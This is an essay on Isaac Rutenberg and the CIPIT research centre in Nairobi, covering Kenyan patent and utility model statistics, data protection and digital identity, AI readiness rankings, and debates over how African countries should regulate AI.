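# Isaac Rutenberg on technology law and AI policy in Africa

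## From patent law to a technology law centre in Nairobi, 2005 to 2018

Isaac Rutenberg is a chemist and patent lawyer who founded the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University's law school in Nairobi, Kenya. He is important to AI policy in Africa largely because of CIPIT. A Creative Commons profile of the centre's current director, *Melissa Omino*, describes it as the leading AI policy hub in Eastern Africa. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded the centre's AI policy work through the Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) programme. Rutenberg has also written, mostly with co-authors, on whether an AI system can be the inventor on a patent, and contributed to a 2023 book on AI and African law. Before their work on AI, he and his colleagues spent years studying who uses Kenya's patent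 system and what happens to Kenyans' personal data.

### Training and posts

Rutenberg trained as a scientist before studying law. According to the profile *Isaac Rutenberg* from Open AIR, a research network on African innovation, he earned bachelor's degrees in chemistry and in mathematics and computer science at the Colorado School of Mines. He then earned a chemistry PhD at the California Institute of Technology, where he worked on high-performance polymers under the Nobel laureate Robert Grubbs, and a law degree at Santa Clara University.

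He practised patent law in the San Francisco Bay Area before becoming an academic. In an undated Business Daily interview, *The law professor who looks like 'Jesus'*, he said that a researcher in the United States struggles to find a niche, whereas in Kenya "everything needs to be studied". He has continued to practise, and is licensed to act before the American, Kenyan and African regional patent offices.

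He founded CIPIT in 2012 and led it until 2022. CIPIT now lists Melissa Omino, an intellectual property specialist, as director and Rutenberg as founder, so older pages that call him director, including the Business Daily interview, are out of date. Work the centre has published since 2022 is therefore not necessarily his. He remains an associate professor at Strathmore. According to the Open AIR profile, he has more recently become an adviser to the chief executive of CIFOR-ICRAF, a forestry and agroforestry research body, where he is developing a programme on emerging technologies (mainly AI), climate change and land management.

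### Who uses Kenya's patent system

A patent lets its owner stop others from exploiting an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date, in return for publishing how it works. The invention must be new, useful in industry and "inventive", meaning more than a small step beyond earlier technology. A utility model is easier to get because it needs no inventive step. It also costs less and, in Kenya, lasts ten years from filing. Its supporters think it suits developing countries, where a useful advance is often a modest change that makes an existing machine work in local conditions.

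In *Do patents and utility model certificates encourage innovation in Kenya?*, Rutenberg and Mwangi (2017) checked the records of the Kenya Industrial Property Institute (KIPI), the national patent office, to see whether Kenyans used either right. They counted about 725 patents up to August 2016, of which only 87 (12%) belonged to local applicants. There were only 108 utility models, of which 94 belonged to local applicants and 13 had no data. Individuals filed most of the applications, while companies and universities filed few. M-Pesa, the mobile money service that is Kenya's best-known innovation, had no local patent protection. Rutenberg and Mwangi concluded that these rights had not driven innovation in Kenya.

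That is a fair reading of the grants, but local applicants had also filed 1,313 patent applications and 609 utility model applications since 1990. CIPIT acknowledges in its summary of the article that these filings somewhat contradict the picture from grants alone. Many people were trying to use the system without success.

*Utility Model Protection in Kenya*, a companion article by Rutenberg and Makanga (2016), examines what happened to them at the patent office. KIPI's examiners had checked utility model applications for novelty and usefulness for 20 years. On 1 May 2014 KIPI stopped these checks and began granting certificates to almost anyone whose paperwork was in order. The change gave Rutenberg and Makanga a chance to compare the two regimes within one country and one office. They sampled 39 of the 108 certificates and checked the claims, the sentences that define what the owner controls,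 for six kinds of formal error, such as a claim that runs over several sentences or depends on a drawing.

| | Examined (1993 to April 2014) | Unexamined (May 2014 to April 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per year | 20.5 | 108.5 |
| Certificates granted | 51 | 57 |
| Certificates granted per year | 2.5 | 28.5 |
| Certificates reviewed | 17 | 22 |
| Reviewed certificates with no error | 2 | 4 |
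| Errors per reviewed certificate | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Grants per year rose more than elevenfold while the average number of errors fell slightly, so the authors' conclusion that quality declined must depend on how bad the worst errors were. They found claims written as loose narrative only among the unexamined certificates. One such certificate covered a perpetual motion machine. In at least three cases, an examiner rejected the claims, the applicant converted the application to a utility model, and KIPI then granted the same claims without amendment.

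These cases are striking but few. Rutenberg and Makanga did not test whether the claims were new, which is the main thing an examiner checks. Of the 57 unexamined certificates, 50 came from applications filed before May 2014, when applicants still expected examination. Rutenberg and Makanga also state that they favoured examination before they began the study.

Their legal argument is stronger. In 2000 a Kenyan High Court judge declined to look behind a registered patent, treating it as valid until the proper body revoked it. Such deference is plausible only for a certificate that has been examined. The owner of an unexamined one has no assurance that it will survive a challenge, and a rival sued for infringement may have to pay for the scrutiny that the patent office skipped. But examination takes the office time and money, and it pushes applicants towards hiring a lawyer, since the authors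 say most patent agents in Kenya do not know how to draft an application. This would bring work to Rutenberg's own profession. The authors still thought examination was worthwhile, partly because they did not believe that fewer certificates would mean less innovation.

KIPI said it stopped examining utility models because the Industrial Property Act 2001 lists the section on examination among those that "shall not apply" to them. Rutenberg and Makanga thought the phrase could mean that KIPI must not examine them, must examine them, or may choose. They preferred a reading that allowed examination, and knew of no court decision on the question. In *Utility Models in Kenya* (2025), which he wrote alone, Rutenberg described the view that the Act did not authorise examination as "reviewed and refuted", which is more than the earlier article established. KIPI has not resumed examination.

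The 2025 chapter also updates the figures. From 2020 to 2023, local applicants obtained 200 of the 210 utility models granted and 65 of the 162 patents (40%). Rutenberg compares that 40% with 23% for the period to 2016. But in his article with Mwangi, 23% is the share of patents filed first in Kenya, by local or foreign applicants, and the local share was 12%. The local share therefore grew more than he reports.

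The other trend he reports, strong growth in company filings for utility models, is doubtful. He puts the company share at 20% of those granted up to 2016 and 40% in the recent group, but Rutenberg and Makanga had counted 50 company-owned certificates among the 100 they checked, 24 of them held by a single firm. Unless the 20% figure counts each company only once, the company share fell.

Rutenberg now calls the utility model a valuable instrument for local innovators, a more favourable view than the one he reached with Mwangi. Both views can be right, since people may well want a cheap right that did not prompt them to invent anything. None of the three works measures what Kenyans would have invented without the utility model.

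### Personal data before the 2019 Act

Data protection law limits how companies and governments collect and use information about identifiable people. Kenya had no general data protection statute until November 2019. Article 31 of the 2010 constitution established a right to privacy, and telecommunications regulations of the same year required consent for automated marketing. A data protection bill had been in draft for years, and the country had no dedicated regulator to hear complaints.

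CIPIT did much of its early technology work in this gap, and Rutenberg's colleagues wrote most of it. From June 2016 the centre measured Kenyan internet networks with tools from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a project that tests for online censorship. OONI's *Kenya* reported on five months of almost daily tests, covering 1,357 web addresses from four points in the country, and found almost no signs of blocking. CIPIT was the local partner and helped update the list of addresses.

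CIPIT's *Safaricom and internet traffic tampering* (2017), a brief with no named authors, reports a different test on five networks. The researchers sent a deliberately malformed web request to a server that should return it unchanged. If the request comes back altered, some device on the way (a "middle-box") has probably handled it. Only Safaricom, the country's leading operator, showed signs of a middle-box, starting on 10 February 2017. CIPIT wrote to the company on 20 February. Four days later, Safaricom's engineers denied on a call that they had any such device, and by 27 February the requests were coming back intact.

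The timing is suspicious, and CIPIT concluded that the company had either removed the middle-box or reconfigured it to escape the test, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. CIPIT acknowledges in its brief that operators also use middle-boxes for harmless purposes, such as storing copies of popular pages. An altered test request does not show that anyone read or censored a customer's traffic. The dates are also inconsistent, since another passage has the interference lasting into early March. CIPIT's request that Safaricom publicly explain what it was running, made six months before a general election, was better justified.

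The centre's largest study of personal data in these years focused on that election. Kenya had adopted biometric voter registration after the disputed 2007 election and the violence that followed, and by 2017 the electoral commission held records, including all ten fingerprints, for 19.6 million registered voters. In *Biometric Technology, Elections, and Privacy*, Muthuri, Karanja and colleagues (2018) examined how well the law and the commission protected those records. They reviewed the law, interviewed the commission, regulators and telecoms companies, and ran an online survey through law schools about campaign text messages. Rutenberg appears in the acknowledgements but is not an author.

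The survey drew 228 people who had received unsolicited campaign texts. Official guidelines required senders to get consent first, but 99% of respondents had never subscribed to a political messaging service and only 4% had given a politician their number. Seventy per cent said the texts correctly identified where they voted, and hardly anyone complained to the authorities.

Muthuri and colleagues found no sign that campaigns had used fingerprints or other biometric data. They suspected that someone had combined names and voting places from the register with telephone subscriber records. The commission told them that it supplied the register on request with only names, electoral areas and shortened identity numbers, and kept voters' phone numbers for internal use. At one point, though, anyone who knew a person's identity number could look up that person's polling station online or by text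 message. The accuracy of the campaign texts is good evidence that voter details were circulating, but it doesn't show who released them.

The survey is weak evidence about Kenyans in general because its respondents came through law schools. It counted only people who had received texts, so it cannot show how common the texts were. Yet the report presents one result as the opinion of "74% of Kenyans". When the study came out in May 2018, The Star's *How rogue IEBC staff minted cash from sale of voters data* (2018) accused commission employees of selling the data, a charge the study did not make.

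### Digital identity and the Data Protection Act

Rutenberg then co-wrote a study of digital identity, *Kenya's Identity Ecosystem* (Schoemaker, Kirk and Rutenberg, 2019). It started from the observation that Kenyans now needed official identification for nearly everything, from voting to buying a SIM card. Between April and June 2019, the researchers interviewed people in government, business and civil society, and held focus groups with women and girls. They reported that some ethnic minorities still could not get the national identity card and that women faced exploitative officials. Some digital lenders were also collecting borrowers' contact lists and social media activity with little oversight.

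The three authors urged foreign donors to make support for state identity systems conditional on clear legal rules. They were pessimistic about getting those rules, and reported speculation that the government, itself one of the largest holders of personal data, did not really want a data protection law. If one passed, they expected large exemptions for state agencies.

The law came sooner than that mood suggested. In March 2019 the government had launched Huduma Namba ("service number"), a scheme to give every citizen and registered foreigner a unique number in one central database. Opponents challenged it in court, partly over privacy. Kenya's Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage acknowledges in *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act* that these concerns sped up the legislation. The president signed the Act on 8 November 2019 and it took effect on 25 November, according to the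 text published by Kenya Law, *Data Protection Act* (2019). It created a Data Protection Commissioner, gave individuals rights over their data and placed duties on the organisations that hold it.

In *Expert Commentary*, Rutenberg noted that the process had taken more than a decade and that the Act was similar in many ways to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The Act was relevant to the problem his colleagues had documented in 2017. Mosero (2022) explains that voter registration, inspection of the register and political campaigning must now all comply with it.

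Kenya adopted the regulations needed to put the Act into practice only between 2020 and 2021, according to CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda Data Protection*. In December 2020 Mutung'u and Rutenberg complained in *Digital ID and Risk of Statelessness* that the Act was still not operational, while the government said it had already enrolled about 38 million people in Huduma Namba. The High Court had barred the collection of DNA and location data, and had allowed the rest of the scheme on condition that a comprehensive regulatory framework came first. The government responded with regulations that Parliament never debated.

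Besides privacy, they objected that enrolment required an existing document, such as a birth certificate or identity card, which shut out people without one. Their main example is the Nubians, whom the British settled in Kenya after the First World War and whom officials for decades did not recognise as a Kenyan tribe. The government argued that a central register would expose fraudulent identity cards, improve security and spare people from carrying several documents. Mutung'u and Rutenberg replied that a register built on old documents would exclude the same people as before, and that linking health insurance and social security to a system run by the interior ministry lets the state track people who most need those services. Their legal commentary did not survey the people affected, but the argument about documents follows from the enrolment rules. Many members of these communities who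 did have papers still enrolled themselves and their children, hoping to spare the children the same trouble.

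## The first arguments about AI in Africa, 2019 to 2021

CIPIT took up AI while Rutenberg was still working on digital identity. A workshop in Nairobi from 3 to 5 April 2019 led to AI4D's *A roadmap for artificial intelligence for development in Africa*. According to VideoLectures' *Network of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) 2019*, the organisers wanted to find out what AI research was being done in sub-Saharan Africa and build a network of the people doing it. Sixty African and international experts took part, including Arthur Gwagwa, a CIPIT researcher who was already studying bias in algorithms, as he explained in AI4D's *Arthur Ernest Gwagwa, Strathmore University on why education in AI is important* (2019).

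In September 2020 AI4D invited bids to run two AI policy research centres, one for English-speaking and one for French-speaking Africa. CIPIT received a grant for such a centre, and AI4D's *Developing responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* names Rutenberg as principal investigator. The centre was to give policymakers in Eastern Africa timely research on "responsible" AI, meaning AI that is ethical, rights-based, inclusive and sustainable. It was also meant to investigate the harms and benefits of AI in Africa, train policymakers and business leaders, and help African experts be heard in international forums. The grant's premise was that African countries should adopt AI, and its purpose was to find out how they could do so responsibly.

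IDRC also commissioned the 2019 readiness index and helped fund the 2020 article discussed below, though both carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

### The 2019 readiness index

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, began ranking governments' readiness for AI in 2017. Miller and Stirling (2019), in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, extended the ranking from the mostly rich members of the OECD to 194 governments. They used 11 indicators to score how prepared each government was to use AI in public services. Two covered governance, recording whether the country had a data protection law and whether it had a national AI strategy. The other nine covered data and infrastructure, skills, and the quality of government, with measures such as the number of AI start-ups and the range of online public services. Miller and Stirling rescaled each indicator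 to run from 0 to 1 and added them up, so the highest possible score was 11. Singapore came first with 9.186.

Miller and Stirling did not estimate missing figures, so a government lost points wherever a source had no data on it. This is partly why China ranked only 20th. They acknowledge that the rule tended to favour countries with stronger economies.

Kenya scored 5.672 and came 52nd, the best result in Africa. Its neighbours ranged from Uganda in 91st place to Somalia in last.

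Rutenberg alone wrote the index's commentary on Africa. He noted that only 12 of the continent's 54 countries were in the top 100, but thought the outlook was positive. Google was opening a research centre in Accra, the University of Lagos had launched an AI hub, and developers were applying AI to local problems, for example to provide sexual health advice in Kenya and tackle illegal fishing in West Africa. He admitted that much of this evidence was anecdotal because hardly anyone had studied AI in Africa systematically. He expected better data and higher rankings as interest grew. He concluded that governments would need strong, coherent AI policies to benefit from these developments and protect their citizens from harm.

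He also argued that indices undercount African innovation because they rely on measures such as patent applications. He and Mwangi had earlier found that M-Pesa had no local patent protection, which supports the general point. But patent applications were only one of ten components in one of the 11 indicators, so they can explain little of Africa's low ranking. The missing data, which he also mentions, probably mattered more.

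### What later editions show

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced the most recent edition, which is dated 2025. The table compares its results with those of 2019.

| Country | 2019 rank (of 194) | 2025 rank (of 195) |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 111 | 52 |
| South Africa | 68 | 65 |
| Mauritius | 60 | 67 |
| Kenya | 52 | 68 |
| Nigeria | 107 | 70 |
| Rwanda | 99 | 74 |
| Ethiopia | 126 | 91 |
| Tanzania | 93 | 93 |
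| Uganda | 91 | 113 |
| Somalia | 194 | 164 |
| South Sudan | 191 | 194 |

Some sources give different figures for 2025 because Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. For example, The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria ranks 72nd in AI readiness as Egypt leads region* put Kenya 65th.

Sixteen African countries are now in the top 100, up from 12, and there are still none in the top 50. These changes are weak evidence of progress, because the 2025 edition measures something broader, how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and uses 69 indicators instead of 11. Rankings also moved sharply between earlier editions. In 2020 Kenya fell to 71st, while Mauritius rose to 45th. Seychelles was 90th in 2019, 68th in 2020 and 140th in 2025, and its government is unlikely to have changed that much. Rutenberg had written that future editions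 would show whether Africa's progress continued, but they can't show this because the method has kept changing.

### The late-mover argument

In the commentary, Rutenberg expected AI to eliminate fewer jobs in Africa than in other regions, even if it spread as widely there. Workers in farming and construction typically earned less than US$10 a day, so robots would not be worth buying until they became much cheaper. He also thought AI would hardly affect the large informal sector. Africa did little AI research, so most tools would come from abroad and fit local conditions badly. For instance, a self-driving lorry designed for American or European roads was unlikely to work on most African roads without substantial changes.

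He then argued that this delay could give African countries a "late-mover advantage". Better technology would eventually remove many of these obstacles. By then, African countries could study the successes and mistakes of the pioneers, which he defined as the top 50 countries in the index. Mobile networks, which had already spread quickly across the continent, would help these countries adopt the most effective kinds of AI in a form that suited them.

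He made a similar point in an undated interview with AI4D while he was CIPIT's director. He judged the impact of African AI projects so far to be "quite minimal", and thought it helpful that the rest of the world had already exposed some of the pitfalls. But he added that Africans were already encountering some of these problems. He said he would most like AI to get African farm produce to international markets. Much of it goes to waste, and he hoped better analysis of distribution data would help, though he accepted that AI could not fix many of the structural causes.

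The late-mover argument is most convincing when applied to law and policy. IDRC staff applied it this way in AI4D's *The Government AI Readiness Index 2019*, quoting Rutenberg in support of smarter AI policies and institutions, though his own passage was mainly about adopting the technology. A government can borrow from a tested law with little effort, as Kenya did for its Data Protection Act, but putting the Act into practice took longer.

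The 2025 index shows a similar gap. Nigeria scores 80.5 out of 100 for policy capacity, above France's 77.5, but only 39.1 for AI infrastructure, against France's 76.3. Copying does not guarantee good policy either. Iida and colleagues count 29 sub-Saharan countries with an AI strategy in place or under way, but only 13 commit to monitoring risks and only four set out a detailed method for assessing them.

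The argument is weaker for the technology itself. If Africa does little AI research, it is unclear who will adapt the foreign lorry to African roads. Its manufacturer will do so only if the market is worth the cost. Rutenberg's appeal to mobile networks does not solve this problem, because a network lets people use a system without giving them any say in its design. Many people cannot even use the system. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa* (Gwagwa, Kraemer-Mbula et al., 2020), which Rutenberg co-wrote, reports that 60% of African women own a mobile phone, but only 18% of these owners can go online.

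Countries that move late may also find that others already own the industry and write its rules. Gwagwa and colleagues cite 2018 research that found 90% of funding for East African start-ups had gone to foreign founders. They also note that a "global" AI forum hosted by France in 2019 included nobody from an institution in Africa, Latin America or any Asian country except Japan. Oxford Insights' chief executive now expects a clearer divide between a few "model makers" and the "model takers" who must manage the effects of AI that others have built. The IDRC staff who quoted Rutenberg warned that countries with unprepared governments could become testing grounds for AI systems.

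There may also be less time to learn than Rutenberg assumed. Low wages delay the purchase of robots, but they have much less effect on software that answers customers or drafts contracts, which a company can sell online in Nairobi as soon as it does in London. He listed customer service staff and lawyers among the workers at risk.

### Gender, language and work

The 2020 article, a review of existing literature, set out what African policymakers should pay attention to. Rutenberg wrote it with Gwagwa, the economists Erika Kraemer-Mbula and Nagla Rizk, and the law professor Jeremy de Beer. They compared a list of AI policy problems drawn up for rich countries with one drawn up for poorer countries, and found that both included equity, privacy and labour. They set privacy aside because they were less sure it needed a distinctly African response. This is a surprising choice for CIPIT, given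 its work on voter data and identity cards, and the article itself mentions governments in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe using AI to control citizens.

Gwagwa and colleagues saw both promise and danger for women. Egyptian women had begun driving for ride-hailing platforms, in a trade that men had dominated. But 92% of employed women in sub-Saharan Africa work informally, and they are often missing from official data. In Uganda, many women cannot open a bank account because they have no identity papers or utility bills. A lender's algorithm then has no record of them and may deny them credit as well. Rutenberg and Mutung'u raised the same problem about Huduma Namba. Gwagwa and colleagues document the gaps in the data well, but they do not cite any tests of an African lender's algorithm, so the harm to borrowers is a reasonable inference that still needs evidence.

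Their second concern was cultural and linguistic diversity. About 17% of the world's languages, many of them African, have too little text online to train language software. Companies abroad have little reason to fill the gap, but African researchers had started to do so. Masakhane, a volunteer project with more than 140 contributors in 17 African countries, had published machine translation results for over 29 African languages by February 2020. Masakhane is an encouraging example for the late-mover argument because the volunteers did not wait for a foreign supplier to adapt its product.

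The section on labour develops Rutenberg's 2019 commentary. The World Bank had warned in 2016 that automation could affect a larger share of occupations in developing countries than in rich ones. The section argues in reply that much depends on whether automation pays. About 54% of workers in sub-Saharan Africa are in agriculture, and farms of two hectares or less make up 40% of the farmland. Farmers with small plots and cheap labour have little reason to buy a robot that picks weeds. AI that forecasts droughts or advises on fertiliser could even increase the demand for farm workers by raising yields. Both claims can be true, because a job can be technically easy to automate even when wages are too low to make replacing the worker worthwhile. This also means that the protection lasts only as long as wages stay low relative to the price of machines.

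The article identifies more problems than solutions. It takes most of its policy ideas from UNESCO's 2020 draft recommendation on AI ethics, which urged states to keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems, assess how language software affects endangered languages, and prevent monopolies. The authors concluded that African countries could learn from experience elsewhere but would have to develop their own approach, a more cautious version of the late-mover argument.

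### Defining an African AI stakeholder

If African countries are to choose their own approach to AI, someone has to decide whose interests count. In *AI in Africa*, Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg (2021) tried to answer this question with a framework for classifying stakeholders, which they define broadly as the groups that affect AI in Africa or are affected by it.

The framework comes from business ethics. The authors treat the whole African AI sector as if it were a corporation, and start from the principle that every stakeholder has moral worth, whether or not they matter to its profits. Stakeholders can make "normative claims", or claims about how things ought to be, based on three interests. Fair economic opportunity is the ability to meet one's material needs and improve one's prospects. Political equality is the ability to influence public rules. Authenticity is the ability to maintain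 an individual or communal identity. The authors derive two roles from each interest.

| Interest | Role | Who fills it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | Capitalist | Those who put in resources and expect a share of the gains | Investor |
| Economic opportunity | Beneficiary | Those whose finances change because they use the system | Clinic using a medical AI tool |
| Political equality | Regulator | Those who make the rules | Legislature |
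| Political equality | Activist | Those whose political or civil rights are affected | Citizens |
| Authenticity | Authenticator | Those inside the process who hold a company to its stated values | Employee |
| Authenticity | Advocate | Those who expect a system to respect community norms | Local community |

Each role can be primary, secondary or tertiary, which makes 18 categories. These levels describe how close a group is to the development and use of an AI system, not how important the group is.

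Wairegi and colleagues briefly describe using the framework to study the shortage of women in African AI jobs, where it helped them ask whether company owners (primary capitalists) or hiring managers (secondary capitalists) were more responsible. They do not use it to analyze a named system. CIPIT later applied the framework to national AI strategies and data protection laws in its *AI Stakeholder Framework Dashboard*, which does not credit Rutenberg.

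Hello Tractor, a platform that lets Nigerian farmers hire tractors on demand, shows how the framework would work. Its investors and developers are primary capitalists, and a farmer who earns more by hiring a tractor is a primary beneficiary. If a labourer loses work because the tractor does it faster, the paper's definitions make the labourer a secondary "beneficiary", because the labourer did not use the platform or put resources into it and was affected through someone else's decision. The framework therefore includes a person whom a list of investors and customers would leave out. But it has no separate category for people who are harmed, and no rule for weighing the labourer's loss against the farmer's gain.

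The authors acknowledge this second problem. They state that the framework does not resolve conflicts between stakeholders or deal with differences in their power, and suggest handling these case by case, but these are the decisions regulators most need help with. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. The paper lists regulatory agencies as secondary stakeholders in one place and as primary regulators in another.

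It is also debatable how African the framework is. The authors say that its emphasis on relationships suits cultures that value consensus, and part of the underlying theory was written with companies in developing countries in mind. They also call for an assessment that does not rely on "dominant Western voices". Yet their examples of sources with the top reliability grade were the New York Times, the Economist, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal.

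### AI and climate adaptation

Rutenberg and two CIPIT colleagues also wrote a 2021 handbook chapter on climate change. According to CIPIT's *Use and impact of artificial intelligence on climate change adaptation in Africa*, they wanted to know whether African developers were using AI to help the region adapt. Climate change is likely to hit Africa especially hard, partly because so many people there depend on farming. AI can improve forecasts of floods, droughts and migration, but rich countries have developed most of the tools using data about themselves.

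The chapter describes more African activity than the global rankings suggest, including drones that check the health of fruit trees in South Africa and cheap sensors that monitor air quality in Uganda. One project resembles what Rutenberg had in mind when he wrote about late movers. IBM researchers in Johannesburg took software developed in China to predict air pollution and adapted it to a city with eight monitoring stations instead of 35. The project drew on a pioneer's work, but it still needed local researchers and ways around the missing data.

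In the chapter, Rutenberg and his colleagues worried most about data. Africa has fewer weather stations and shorter climate records than other regions, and some of its records are on paper or for sale. They wanted climate data to be free for everyone to use, but understood why African weather agencies might charge for it, since selling data is common in rich countries. They thought it unfair to expect African governments to give their data away just because they had needed foreign help to collect it.

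They were also wary of even accurate predictions of migration crises. A forecast could help aid agencies prepare, but it could also frighten investors and raise tensions, helping to cause the crisis it predicted. It might also encourage foreign governments to push for regime change.

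## A legal framework for AI in Africa, 2023

Rutenberg ended his 2019 commentary by calling for strong, coherent AI policies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues, 2023) discusses what such policies should contain. Rutenberg edited the book with Caroline Ncube and Tobias Schonwetter of the University of Cape Town and Desmond Oriakhogba of the University of the Western Cape. IDRC supported it with an AI4D grant through CIPIT.

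Rutenberg and his three co-editors wrote the first and last of the book's 16 chapters together, and other scholars wrote the rest. The last chapter summarises those scholars' work, and many of its recommendations came from them.

### Piecemeal rules and five alternatives

Africa had no common framework for regulating AI when the book came out. Governments had mostly set up institutions and published strategies. Nigeria opened a national centre for AI and robotics in 2020, Egypt adopted a strategy in 2021, and Rwanda adopted a national AI policy in April 2023. When AI caused a legal problem, officials had to rely on laws written for other purposes. Following a 2023 article by Adams and others, Ncube and colleagues call this approach "piecemeal" and say it makes responsible AI hard to enforce.

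The editors offer little evidence that piecemeal law is the cause. A regulator without money or trained staff would also struggle to enforce a single AI law, and they report that African lawmakers don't yet fully understand how AI affects each sector.

The editors looked for alternatives in a study by the consultancy EY, which identified five approaches after examining eight jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

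| Approach | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Core principles | Rules follow agreed principles, such as the OECD's on human rights, transparency, sustainability and risk management |
| Risk-based | Rules focus on the dangers that AI poses to values such as security, privacy and non-discrimination |
| Regulatory sandbox | Businesses test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision |
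| Sectoral | Each area of society that AI affects has its own rules |
| General | AI rules form part of a wider digital policy on matters such as privacy, cyber security and intellectual property |

The first three concern what the rules contain and the last two how much they cover, so a country can combine them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies across sectors, sorts AI systems by risk and provides for sandboxes. The editors also mention executive orders, citing the one President Biden signed in October 2023. An order is quick to issue but easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

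The editors accept that sandboxes help both businesses and regulators learn, but warn that a sandbox may put commercial interests first and weaken safeguards for consumers and the public. They give no example of this, but the risk is easy to see, since firms often join because some rules are relaxed.

### What the editors want

Ncube and colleagues ask that any framework be "home-grown", flexible enough to let African AI develop, and produced through open consultation. They also ask that it serve the development goals in Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term plan. They do not choose between a general law and a set of sectoral ones.

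The sectoral recommendations make "home-grown" more concrete. Much of Africa's mining is small-scale and uses rudimentary methods, so the editors want mining rules to address those miners' technological problems. Many households still cook with firewood and light their homes with candles, so energy law must widen access to modern energy before AI can be of much use in that sector.

The editors list five issues that a general law should address:

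- bias in AI, including gender, ethnic and racial bias
- privacy and data protection, especially for sensitive data about health, finance and indigenous knowledge
- a human-centred approach to AI, and a human-rights approach to making laws about it
- a balance between protecting AI technology and letting people obtain and use it, with "pre-eminence" for rules that promote access and use
- a commitment to development and the public interest among investors and regulators

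Most of this list would fit in a European or OECD document. The fourth item is more distinctive, and the editors justify it by Africa's shortage of the datasets that developers need. It therefore concerns access to data as well as to finished products.

It is hard to reconcile with their advice on health care, where they say that protecting human rights "must trump" the fear of holding back innovation. They think this fear often makes legislators too lax. Health is also one of the sectors where developers most need data.

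### A hospital and its patient records

Suppose a public hospital in Nairobi wants to train a model to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It needs thousands of images linked to diagnoses. But data protection laws, including Kenya's 2019 Act, treat health records as especially sensitive, and the hospital should use no more of them than it needs. The editors regard this conflict as the most important one in African health care.

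Their concern about bias makes the conflict worse, because the hospital has to know each patient's sex and ethnicity to find out whether the model works equally well for women and for ethnic minorities. A hospital that collected less data would protect privacy better, but it might never discover that the model was missing cases in one group.

The editors' two priorities are compatible if access comes first where the obstacle is copyright, secrecy or incompatible record systems, and patients' rights come first wherever the data could identify someone. The hospital could then train the model on its own computers, using records without names and with patients' permission or another clear legal basis. A doctor would check each diagnosis. But the editors don't make this distinction between obstacles, and a company that wanted the records could cite their fourth item. Removing names also doesn't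 fully protect patients' privacy, because a rare illness and a home village may be enough to identify someone.

The choice between general and sectoral law would matter too. A law that covered only health care would bind the hospital, but might not bind an insurer that later bought the model to set premiums. A general AI law could cover both, but would be unlikely to specify how accurate the model must be before a doctor may rely on it. Kenya would probably need both a general law on rights and health-specific rules on clinical testing. The editors' position allows this combination but includes no guidance for legislatures on how to design it.

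A sandbox might let the hospital try the model for six months under supervision. The regulator could safely waive some paperwork, but the editors' warning would apply if it waived consent or the doctor's check, because patients would then bear the risk of a product from which the developer hoped to profit.

The five issues also do not settle who should compensate a patient whose tuberculosis the model missed. The final chapter's only explicit call for liability rules concerns AI used in environmental impact assessments.

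### Whether to regulate early

Gitau and Kitonga (2024) argue in *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa* that African governments should wait to regulate AI. Shikoh Gitau runs Qhala, a digital innovation company, and Kavengi Kitonga is an AI researcher. They expect regulation eventually, but think strict rules now would stifle a young industry and distract from its real problems.

Gitau and Kitonga name four such problems. African developers lack good local data and computing power. Of the world's 500 most powerful commercially available computer systems, only one was in Africa, in Morocco. Few universities teach AI, so students often have to move or study remotely. It is also unclear whether AI products made for African markets can earn a profit. They argue that, until these conditions improve, most countries could not enforce an AI law effectively and existing privacy and data protection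 rules are sufficient.

The book came out three months earlier, so its editors do not answer this argument directly, but they agree with much of it. They also want flexible rules, and their contributors describe the same shortages of data, skills and infrastructure. Rutenberg's own late-mover argument partly supports waiting.

But the editors have two good replies. The first is that existing laws leave gaps. Data protection law governs how the Nairobi hospital uses its records but does not ensure that the resulting diagnoses are accurate. This gap matters even in a country with no AI industry to stifle, because its hospitals and banks can buy systems from abroad.

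The other reply is that some regulation helps developers. In a chapter on data governance, Hanani Hlomani examined whether African law supports the supply, exchange and security of data. The editors conclude from his work that existing national and regional laws do not do so well enough for AI. A law requiring public bodies to publish their data in compatible formats would ease the first of Gitau and Kitonga's four problems.

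Gitau and Kitonga's strongest argument is about enforcement. A demanding law without a capable regulator may burden honest local firms while others ignore it. This is a reason to start with a few duties in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine and credit, and to train regulators before adding more. Neither side measures how regulation has affected African AI companies, so how much it would hinder innovation remains a guess.

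### Whether to copy the EU

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when the editors finished the book. Drawing on chapters about mining, energy and agriculture, they advise African governments to write laws that fit local needs "rather than adopting European or other models". Gitau and Kitonga similarly object that regulators too often ignore differences between countries' technology sectors. Unlike the EU, many African governments can't assume widespread electricity, abundant data in their main languages or well-funded regulators.

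There is still a reasonable case for copying European law. A small government saves time by starting from a finished text. African companies that sell AI in Europe must meet European rules anyway, so similar laws at home would spare them from complying with two different systems.

The editors' own recommendations rely heavily on foreign ideas. They recommend the OECD's principles as a basis for regulating AI at work, and they describe with apparent approval how Egypt based its 2023 Charter for Responsible AI on OECD and UNESCO principles. They could reply that borrowing a principle is different from copying a statute, since Egypt adapted widely accepted values, such as fairness and transparency, to its own circumstances. This distinction is sensible, but it makes "home-grown" a weaker demand. A government can meet it by checking that each borrowed duty will work locally, and the editors do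 not explain how to check.

### Training data and intellectual property

Copyright is another obstacle to obtaining data, because developers train AI on text, images and recordings, many of which belong to other people. The chapter on this problem presents the arguments of Chijioke Okorie, a law lecturer at the University of Pretoria, rather than Rutenberg's.

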